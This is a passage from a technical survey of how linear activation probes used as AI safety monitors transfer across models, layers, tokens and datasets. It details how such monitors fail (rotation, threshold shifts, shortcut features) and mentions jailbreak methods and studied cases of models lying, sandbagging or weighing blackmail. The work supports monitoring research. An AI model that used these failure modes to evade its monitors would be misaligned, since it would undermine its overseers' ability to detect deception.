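| Correlated feature | The probe follows format, topic or wording instead of the property | Matched examples, in which the feature and the property vary separately |

The old probe's AUROC and its false-positive rate at the old threshold are sensible first checks because neither requires training. The next step is to retrain the probe. Successful retraining rules out missing information as the cause of the failure, but the new probe may have learned a shortcut of its own, so distinguishing a rotation from a correlated feature requires matched examples.

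### Rotation

A small example shows how much a rotation weakens a probe. Two classes of activations have averages 3 units apart, and the noise around each average has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that points from one average to the other measures the full distance of 3. If the line between the averages turns by an angle θ and the probe does not move, the probe measures only 3cosθ, but the noise along it is still 1.

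Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives what this does to AUROC. Take the score of a random positive example minus the score of a random negative one. The difference has a mean of 3cosθ and a standard deviation of √2, and AUROC is the chance that it is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(3cosθ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The last column of the table adds the recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which requires a threshold 2.33 above the average negative score.

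| Angle | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 75% |
| 35° | 0.96 | 55% |
| 60° | 0.86 | 20% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 1% |

AUROC hardly changes over the first 35°, because the cosine falls slowly at small angles and AUROC changes little with separation when it is near 1. Recall at a strict threshold drops much more. A retrained probe would recover all the loss, since the classes are still 3 units apart.

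### Why the angle between two probes is weak evidence

Measuring the angle between probes trained at different points is no substitute for a transfer test, because an angle is hard to interpret in thousands of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016, so nearly all random pairs are within 3° of perpendicular. A cosine of 0.45 (63°) is therefore far above chance, even though the two directions are far from a perfect match.

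*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found a similar cosine, 0.453 on average, between the directions that separate maths problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B and in a version given further reinforcement learning. Newly trained probes still reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the later model. The study never ran the old probe on that model, so we don't know whether it still worked. In the example above, a cosine of 0.453 would reduce AUROC to 0.83. If the classes were 6 units apart instead of 3, AUROC would still be 0.97.

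Probes can also have very different weights but give nearly the same scores. Suppose that activations vary by about 1 along the first coordinate and by only 0.01 along the second. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 2) are 63° apart, yet their scores differ by only about 0.02, apart from a constant. Fitting can easily produce such differences. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that least-squares probes trained without a penalty on their weights put much of their weight on directions in which the activations barely vary, and that this weight mostly fits noise. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained at the same read-out point on different samples of the same data had an average cosine of 0.25, or about 76°.

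Correlated noise has a similar effect, because training tilts a probe's weights to cancel the noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measured this for 150 probes on two models. The median cosine between the probe's weights and the noise-corrected direction separating the classes was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. For the difference of means, it was 0.99 in both. The difference of means also changed much less between training samples, so it is better for measuring a rotation.

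A better measure than the plain angle takes account of how the activations vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes for several kinds of truth and lying on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and compared each pair by

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Unfortunately it is no substitute for a transfer test. It needs a second probe trained on the target data, and anyone with the labels to train one could test the old probe directly.

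When researchers measure the angle between directions from two layers, they also assume that both layers use the same coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that this is often taken for granted.

### Shifted scores

In the unrotated example, with the threshold at 2.33, adding 1 to every activation along the probe leaves AUROC at 0.98 but raises the false-positive rate from 1% to about 9% and recall from 75% to 95%. Subtracting 1 is harder to notice. False positives almost disappear, and recall falls to 37%.

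Checking for a shift requires only harmless examples from the new point. A tester sets the threshold for an intended false-positive rate on one harmless set, then counts the alarms on another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls this comparison calibration transfer. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) ran this test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. A threshold intended to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 14 of 75 (18.67%). If the two sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many alarms would have been under 0.2%.

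The same work calculates that you need at least 29 independent harmless examples to be 95% confident that a threshold's false-positive rate is below 10%, and 59 to be as confident that it is below 5%. By the same arithmetic, 1% takes 299. Harmless examples can't be used to measure recall, so a reset threshold also needs to be checked on some harmful ones.

A moved probe may need a new threshold even when its direction is still useful. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) pooled several datasets of rule violations and unsafe text, computed one difference-of-means direction, and tested it on a dataset they had left out. The average AUROC over eleven such tests was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for directions computed from the tested dataset itself. With one fixed threshold across domains, the false-positive rate at 95% recall rose to 77–94%, so they reset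 the threshold for each domain.

### Probes reused on successor models

Tsatsos measured rotation, ranking and thresholds in the same experiment, but moved probes between related models instead of between layers or tokens. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models (models before chat training) from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, then ran each probe unchanged, at the same layer, on two models derived from its base model. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model made by distillation, in which DeepSeek trained the base model on outputs from its larger R1 model.

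The training data came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, one safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between base model and successor. Yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. OR-Bench is a separate benchmark of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

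The formula partly explains this, since a 35° rotation should reduce AUROC only slightly. But on the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of the class separation that a retrained probe achieved, somewhat more than the 82–86% predicted from the cosines. Some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probes' scores. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from four model families and the pattern did not appear consistently in the chat models.

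Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and found that distillation rotated them by amounts similar to the rotation of the safety direction. A large angle between two models' safety directions is therefore poor evidence that training has changed how the model represents safety in particular.

Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. At their default thresholds, probes on base models flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68%, although AUROC changed by at most 0.042. Thresholds transferred even less well between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

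These results are encouraging for keeping probes after a model update, provided the probes are recalibrated. They are weaker evidence about moving a probe within a model, because a successor starts from the base model's weights and each layer does the same job as before, while a different layer or phase of reasoning may do a different job.

### Reversed sign

A rotation beyond 90° reverses the ranking. In the worked example, AUROC is 0.14 at 120° and 0.02 at 180°. Such a probe still separates the classes well, and multiplying its scores by −1 turns an AUROC of 0.14 into 0.86. But finding out that the sign needs changing requires labelled examples from the new point. Without them, a reversed probe is worse than a useless one, because it gives the most harmful cases the scores that look safest.

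The labels can reverse a probe even if nothing in the model has changed. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled true statements as lies because those statements violate the request. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, probably because it had learned to detect truth but to classify true statements as lies. Factuality directions can reverse during a conversation, but before concluding that one has, it is worth checking that "positive" means the same thing in both places.

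### Missing information

When a probe is moved to an earlier token or layer, the information it needs may be missing because the model has not yet computed the property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of Qwen3-14B to identify which of three kinds of reasoning task a prompt contained. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. A layer-32 probe moved to one of those early layers would have almost no information to read, whatever its direction.

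The retrained probe is also the right baseline for a partial failure. For example, a probe might score 0.98 where it was trained and 0.80 after the move. If a probe retrained at the new point reaches 0.82, nearly all the loss comes from weaker information there. If it reaches 0.98, the information is intact and the old probe is reading it badly.

A failed retraining is less conclusive than a successful one. The new point may have too few labelled examples to fit a vector of several thousand numbers, or the model may encode the property in a way that no flat boundary can separate examples with the property from those without it.

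### A correlated feature

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If every harmful prompt is a short command and every harmless one is a polite question, the probe can reach perfect accuracy by recognising commands. It will then fail wherever the form of the text changes, such as in a reasoning trace, even if the model represents harm the same way there.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on probes meant to detect whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents a prompt as a test or as real use. Researchers had usually trained such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added the two missing combinations, free-form tests and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and matched the lengths of the original two groups. The table shows the share of prompts each probe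 classified as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the format. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so writing style wasn't the cause. The second probe is much better, but it may have learned to recognise the sources of its examples. The free-form tests were all opening lines from one dialogue dataset, and the training and test examples came from the same four groups.

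Depending on its design, a control for format can also remove the property being probed. Sahoo and colleagues took their 100% accurate probe and subtracted from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the probe had detected only format. But each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so subtracting the effect of the dataset also subtracted any linear trace of the reasoning type. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent it. Their result shows that the original 100% is uninformative, but not that the representation is absent.

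In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced the dangerous content in harmful requests but kept the rest of the sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. When the researchers reworded these versions to remove the phrasing typical of harmful requests, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. This is good evidence that phrasing raises the probes' scores. But they report accuracy at only one threshold, so the harmful requests may still have scored higher than their harmless versions.

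Removing words can reverse a probe's ranking. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. A probe that had only lost its information would score about 0.5, so a reversed ranking can be a sign that the probe relied on a correlated feature.

A simpler check is to train a classifier on the text alone and see whether the probe beats it. On XSTest, Tsatsos's best text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.878–0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench, the text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669–0.840, with the lowest probe score, for the Llama model, only 0.03 higher. In Nabi's comparison of maths problems and factual questions, a classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.991, so there is little reason to think the probes detected a mode of reasoning.

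Researchers can also change only the property that a probe is meant to detect. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted or swapped the rule that a compliance detector was supposed to apply, the detection accuracy of their activation probes didn't change. The probes were responding to scenarios that looked like violations, regardless of the rule.

Correlated features can also make a probe look better than it is. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one kind of fact detected lies about another with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six tests. But the lies shared a template, so the probes may have relied on that. Removing known shortcuts doesn't necessarily fix this problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) removed all the shortcuts it had identified from classifiers of malicious prompts, and average AUROC on unseen datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features took their place.

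### New data at the same read-out point

Many of the best-known probe failures involve no change of layer or token. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) averaged layer 15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over the reply and changed only the dataset. A probe trained on role-play deception had an AUROC of 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on another, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on the target datasets reached between 0.869 and 0.950, so the averaged activations did contain the information needed.

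The old training data also contained a direction that would have worked. Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to the 100 directions of greatest variation in the role-play data, then searched for a few that transferred. Using 8 to 15 of these directions, a probe whose weights were trained only on role-play data scored 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. These scores are upper bounds because the search used labels from the target data. When a language model instead chose directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, without any target data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662, respectively.

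Ying and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Their probes transferred well among five kinds of factual and moral truth but scored about 0.55 on lies told to please a user, while one probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Natarajan and colleagues favour separate probes for separate kinds of deception. On the dataset where the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, their better-matched probe reached 0.697, which is much higher but still too low for a reliable alarm.

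Some failures on new data have several causes at once. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B with one set of harmful prompts. It then caught none of the prompts in HarmBench, another harmful set, but flagged 10.2% of the harmless, ordinary instructions in Dolly. The ranking must have failed, in addition to any downward shift in the scores, because no threshold makes a probe with a good ranking flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

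A probe can still work on new data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect whether a mistake could seriously harm the user. Their average AUROC was above 0.91 on varied real-world datasets. This kind of risk may be easier to recognise across settings than deception.

A test of a new layer, token or phase should therefore use the same conversations and labels at the old and new read-out points, with separate conversations for training and testing. If the conversations have to change too, the probe should also be tested on the new conversations at the old read-out point. Suppose a probe's AUROC at the old point falls from 0.95 on the old conversations to 0.70 on the new ones, and its AUROC on the new conversations is 0.68 at the new point. Most of the drop then comes from the change of conversations, and retraining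 at the new point on the old conversations would probably help very little.

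## Moving a probe to another layer

When a probe moves to another layer, the conversation, the token and the label all stay the same, so any drop in performance comes from the change of layer. This move is also the easiest to avoid, because one run of the model produces activations at every layer, and the labeled prompts that trained a probe at layer 20 can train another at layer 31. A developer needs a probe to transfer between layers only if they have its weights but no training data. For everyone else, testing transfer is useful because it shows whether the model represents a property along the same direction across layers, or whether the direction changes while the property stays readable by a probe trained at each layer.

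### What changes from one layer to the next

Each layer adds to a running sum, so a direction that one layer writes should still be there at the next. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured how much of this sum stays the same in Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded it at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and correlated each of its 4,096 coordinates with the same coordinate half a layer later (a layer's two halves are attention and the MLP). The correlations were above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Most coordinates also kept their sign.

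Activations can change a lot across many layers even if each step changes them only slightly. If every half-layer step had a correlation of 0.95 and the changes were unrelated to each other, the correlation across ten layers would be 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A probe also measures a single direction, which may change faster or slower than a typical coordinate.

The first layer is a poor place to move a probe from. Activations enter the model representing the current token and leave it predicting the next one, and much of this change happens in the first layer. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to the model's input and to its final layer, and measured how far each map typically rotates an activation. In GPT-2 large, an older and fairly small model, the rotation from the input to the final layer is 70.5°. After the first layer, 46.3°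 remains, spread across the other layers. These are medians over many directions, so a safety direction could rotate by more or less.

Activations also grow with depth, as Fernando and Guitchounts found for most coordinates. If everything grows by the same factor, the ranking of examples and therefore AUROC stay the same, but examples can cross the threshold. Suppose that w·h averages 3 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones at layer 10, so b = −1 puts the threshold halfway between them. By layer 30 all activations have tripled, and the averages are 9 and −3. The layer 10 probe scores them 8 and −4, which are still on the correct sides of zero. A probe fitted at layer 30 with the same w needs b = −3, and back at layer 10 it scores the two groups 0 and −4. The average harmful prompt lies exactly on the threshold, so the probe misses about half of them.

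The last layers have to put the activation into a form that predicts the next token, because a fixed matrix converts the final activation into a score for every possible token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, translated activations into the words they make the model more likely to say. The top words almost never matched the actual next token in early layers, matched it slightly more often in the middle layers, and matched it much more often in the last few. If a probe for harmful requests is moved to those last layers, the activation there may mostly represent whether the reply will open with "Sure" or "I can't".

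Interpretability researchers ran into these changes when they tried to read a model's predictions before its last layer. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the final matrix to an activation from the middle of the model, skipping the layers in between. This amounts to taking one probe per word from the last layer and using them all at an earlier one. The words it produces are often sensible in later layers and meaningless in earlier ones. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues presented in 2023, learns a separate translation for each layer and applies it to the activation before applying the final matrix.

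A safety probe could use the same trick. If activations at layer m are roughly a linear function of those at layer ℓ, so that h(m) ≈ A·h(ℓ) + c, then a probe from layer m becomes

w·h(m) + b ≈ (Aᵀw)·h(ℓ) + (w·c + b)

and Aᵀw is its translation for layer ℓ. Fitting A and c takes only ordinary text, with no labels for harm or deception. Chang and Bergen used 128,000 tokens to fit maps of this kind. The translated probe would still need a test on labelled examples, because ordinary text may hardly vary along the direction that matters.

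### A matrix of training and test layers

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested transfer between layers directly. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request despite its safety training. One method tells the model to begin its reply with a compliant phrase, and another replaces letters with numerals. The researchers applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and count 10,800 attempts in all. (35 × 300 is 10,500, so the total may include the 300 plain requests.)

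They ran these on five chat models with 28 to 36 layers: Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. An automatic grader decided whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request, and the probes predicted that outcome from the final token of the prompt. For each model, the researchers balanced successes and failures, trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. At each layer they fitted a logistic regression and a small non-linear network with one hidden layer of eight units. Then they tested every probe on every other layer and recorded the accuracies in a matrix.

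Probes worked well on nearby layers, and accuracy fell smoothly with distance. They did better on layers after the one they were trained on than on layers before it. The non-linear probes exceeded 80% accuracy on more pairs of different training and test layers than the linear probes did. Kirch and colleagues suggest that non-linear probes pick up features that are more spread out. A probe with eight hidden units can also read eight directions, so it may lose less accuracy when one of them changes.

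The advantage of moving deeper has at least three possible explanations. First, later layers retain much of the information in earlier ones and add more that the earlier ones lack. Second, probes tested at the layer they were trained on were slightly more accurate at deeper layers, so deeper test layers have a higher ceiling. Third, activations that grow with depth can produce the same asymmetry without changing direction, as in the example with layers 10 and 30. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can't distinguish between these explanations. Using AUROC would remove the effect of uniform growth, and comparing each cell with a probe retrained at the test layer would remove the effect of the ceiling.

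The 80% cut-off has a similar problem. Gemma and Qwen showed the weakest transfer, but their probes were also the least accurate before being moved. A probe that rarely reaches 80% at its own layer is unlikely to reach it at another, even if moving it doesn't lower its accuracy.

It is also unclear what the probes learned. Some jailbreak methods worked far better than others. On Ministral, for example, the best succeeded more than 90% of the time and the median one 26%. A probe could therefore predict success quite well just by recognising the method. When Kirch and colleagues tested probes on a method left out of training, mean accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, though Ministral was an exception. The matrices may partly show how well information about the jailbreak method survives a change of layer.

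Even so, this is good evidence that a linear probe can still work when moved a few layers, and the smooth decline is what a slowly changing sum would produce. It is much weaker evidence that the probe would work as a monitor. A probe with 80% accuracy on balanced data, and errors split evenly between the classes, wrongly flags 20% of failed jailbreaks. Unfamiliar attacks were probably a bigger problem for these probes than a move to a neighbouring layer.

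### Truth directions at different depths

A probe can be nearly perfect at its own layer and still have learned the wrong direction to use at other layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, these probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They then tested each probe at its own layer on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10, AUROC was close to 0, which would happen if the probes detected only whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, probes trained in the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

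Poulis and colleagues traced this change by comparing two directions, one that reverses under negation and a general one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. A probe moved from layer 7 to a later layer would thus rely on a direction that is weaker there and that already misjudged negated statements at layer 7.

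They compared the directions of probes trained at different layers but did not test any probe at another layer. For simple factual statements, probes from early layers pointed in different directions, while those from late layers pointed in similar ones. The late-layer probes were less similar for arithmetic and for statements that require counting several cities. Angles alone are weak evidence about transfer, for the reasons given earlier. But together with the failure on negation, they suggest that moving a truth probe between two late layers is safer than moving it from an early layer to a late one.

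The prompt can also affect how a direction changes with depth. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they computed the difference-of-means direction between true and false statements for each instruction, then took the cosine between the two directions. The directions were nearly parallel once the model had separated true from false, but they began to diverge at about layer 9 of 32. They became perpendicular and, by the later layers, almost opposite.

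The pattern held across many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the model was prompted to agree with a user's false opinion, and when it played a role with an incentive to deceive, such as a salesperson on commission, but was not told to lie. The direction separating left from right turned in a similar way when the model had to describe where an object was from another person's viewpoint, so the pattern is not specific to truth.

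Two truth probes used for monitoring can therefore agree on every honest answer but disagree on every lie. Suppose a developer trains one at layer 8 and another at layer 30, using only honest answers. When a prompt tells the model to lie, the layer 8 probe should still score true statements above false ones, while the layer 30 probe should score false statements higher.

The simplest explanation is that the late layers represent the answer the model is about to give. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed its instruction, so in the lying condition a true statement always led to a false answer. A direction that separates the two answers would then look like a reversed truth direction. The trials they excluded, in which the model failed to lie, can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because they followed neither the honest path nor the lying one along the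 true-false direction. If this explanation is right, the model starts preparing its answer well before the final layers.

The researchers also copied the outputs of a few attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part) from lying runs into honest ones. Both the answers and the truth direction shifted towards lying, while copying the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers conclude only that the lie and the rotation have a common cause.

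These results don't measure transfer between layers, because the cosine compares two conditions within one layer. It would stay at 1 even if both directions turned together from one layer to the next. The experiment does show that a transfer matrix made from honest answers could have excellent scores and still give no evidence about how the probes perform on lies.

### A common format in the middle layers

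*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes the most ambitious argument for stability across layers. It proposes that a model keeps a small set of representations in a common format that many later processes can read. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a few items at a time become available to many specialised processes. If a safety property were represented in this format, a single probe might read it over a long range of layers.

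The study's main tool is a successor to the logit lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change to an activation alters the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J(ℓ) for each layer, and the lens is

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)·h))

where W is the model's final matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Each word thereby gets its own direction at each layer.

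Later parts of the model seem to respond more strongly to these directions than to others. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified them about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small group of attention heads copied them from token to token. In the study, the common format appears between roughly layer 38 and layer 92, from about a third of the way through the model to shortly before the output. In earlier layers the lens gives mostly noise, and in later layers it gives the next word.

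An experiment that does not depend on the lens supports the lower boundary. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country, then switched abruptly to the other. A probe trained below that boundary might therefore give fewer intermediate scores above it, even if its direction still worked.

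But layers can share a format in this sense without sharing coordinates. The lens needs a separate matrix for every layer because representations change between layers. The researchers compared layers by checking whether words with similar directions at one layer also had similar directions at another. As with the monkeys' memory codes, rotating every direction together would leave that comparison unchanged but could still make a fixed probe fail.

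Many probes may also use information outside the common format. The word directions explained at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained. The common format may well include deception and harm, because the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "fake" when Claude models considered blackmail or falsified results. But a probe trained on examples may not use those directions if others separate its training data better.

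The study found a long middle block of layers with similar geometry and fairly sharp edges. A transfer matrix with the same structure would have high values throughout the block and a sudden drop outside it. Kirch and colleagues instead saw accuracy decline smoothly with distance between layers, though in much smaller models and with a different measure. The Claude study also notes that the edges are more gradual in some models, and that they looked sharper than they are because only some layers were sampled. Its results are a reason to test whether probes transfer within the middle layers, but they don't yet show that probes do.

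### Choosing a layer

Retraining a probe takes little compute, so most developers only have to decide which layer to train it on. Ying and colleagues compared layers by how well truth probes worked on kinds of data not used in training. In all the Llama and Qwen models they tried, probes worked best at an intermediate layer, which was the same for a base model and its chat version. Scores fell in later layers, more so in the base models.

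For ordinary harmful prompts, the choice of layer often makes little difference. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained probes on the final prompt token at each layer of nine models, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on seven safety benchmarks. The average AUROC was 0.933 for the last layer and 0.941 for the best single layer. On Llama 8B, both scored 0.947. On the three Gemma models, using a better layer than the last raised AUROC by about 0.015. Their Geometry-Lite method, which combines scores from all the layers, reached 0.955.

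Sim and Park also examined how a prompt's margin, its signed score relative to the safety boundary, changed with depth. They could identify unsafe prompts mainly by which side of the boundary the prompts were on and for how many layers they stayed there. Movement between layers added little information. Sim and Park fitted a new boundary at every layer, so a direction could rotate a long way without affecting the margin, and their result is consistent with the rotation that Yang and colleagues found. It is strong evidence that harmfulness stays decodable through the model, but it doesn't show whether any single probe could detect it across layers.

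Comparisons of best layers can also mislead when the probes were trained on different data. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct distinguishes tests from real use. They trained a probe at each of 80 layers on each of six training sets, 480 in total, and kept the best layer for each set. The strongest of the six remaining probes scored an AUROC of 0.829 at layer 24, and the weakest, trained on a different set, scored 0.642 at layer 71. Nguyen and colleagues take this gap as support for the view that earlier layers encode the distinction more clearly.

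However, the two probes had different training sets, so the gap could come from the data. For the weakest training set, layer 71 was the best of all 80 layers, so the probe trained on that set at layer 24 scored no higher than 0.642. The four strongest probes are better evidence for the earlier layers, because each had different training data and all came from layer 23 or 24. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layers using the same dataset on which they report the scores.

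An experiment described as a layer swap may not test whether a probe transfers between layers. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, trained probes to detect an attack in which someone else writes the first words of the model's reply. The best layer was 11 in a Mistral model and 1 in a Llama model. Mitra reports a "cross-layer swap" between these layers, with an AUROC of at least 0.958. According to the appendix, Mitra trained a new Llama probe at layer 11 and a new Mistral probe at layer 1. The high scores would then show that the attack can be decoded at both layers, not that a probe trained at one layer works at the other.

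The scores are unusable because errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported, according to a note Mitra added in November 2026. The design would have had the same flaw even with correct code.

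## Moving a probe along the prompt

Moving a probe along the prompt means applying it to a different token's vector at the same layer. Later tokens can attend to more of the conversation, so their vectors may contain information that earlier ones lack. The model may also use different tokens for different purposes. The last word of a request and the template tokens just after it are a good place to look for a difference in purpose, because they can all attend to the whole request.

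### Harmfulness and refusal at neighbouring tokens

Researchers who study refusal have usually read activations at the last token of the whole prompt, a template token just before the reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports a difference-of-means direction that controls refusal in chat models. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations at every layer and token, the models refused less and gave unsafe replies. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Other researchers then often used the direction to detect harmful requests, assuming that a direction for refusal is also a direction for harmfulness.

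Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. So they compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last template token.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't show whether an activation reflects harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They checked whether the activations for each of these requests were more like those for refused harmful requests or those for accepted harmless ones.

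| Request | Closer group at the last request token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

Activations at the last request token tended to group by harmfulness, while those at the last template token tended to group by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues report in a post on the forum LessWrong that they also looked at adjacent positions and found the harmfulness pattern only at the last request token.

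The difference between the two ordinary groups gives one direction at each of the two tokens. In Llama 2, these directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests makes the model refuse them, so this kind of steering can't show that the directions represent different things.

The researchers therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. The prompt describes a request, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this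 to "No".

This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions. The harmfulness direction produces refusals in ordinary use and "Certainly" in this task, so it can't simply promote words of refusal. The refusal direction makes "No" more likely whether or not that is the right answer. A commenter on the forum objected that "No" is an answer here, and that a real refusal would mean declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction works at a shallow level, by triggering words that express refusal. If so, a probe along this direction may detect an upcoming word of refusal rather than a decision to decline.

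### One training set, two different probes

Researchers can train both probes on the same prompts and labels, changing only the token. This works because the usual training set contains harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts. Harmfulness and refusal always occur together in such data, so the correlated-feature problem arises again, and each probe learns mainly whichever feature is stronger at its token.

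In an invented example with two coordinates, the first coordinate at the last template token is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The second is 4 if the model is about to refuse and 0 if it is about to accept. The training groups are harmful requests that the model refuses, with activation (1, 4), and harmless requests that it accepts, with activation (0, 0). The difference-of-means probe is therefore w = (1, 4) with b = −8.5. A harmful request that the model is about to accept has activation (1, 0) and scores −7.5, so the probe misses it. A harmless request that the model is about to refuse has activation (0, 4) and scores +7.5, so the probe wrongly flags it.

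If the training set also contains equal numbers of both exceptions, labelled by harmfulness, the probe becomes w = (1, 0) with b = −0.5 and classifies all four groups correctly, so the template token already contained the information. Real template tokens may not be like this. Zhao and colleagues' comparison shows which difference is larger at each token, but not whether the smaller one is still readable.

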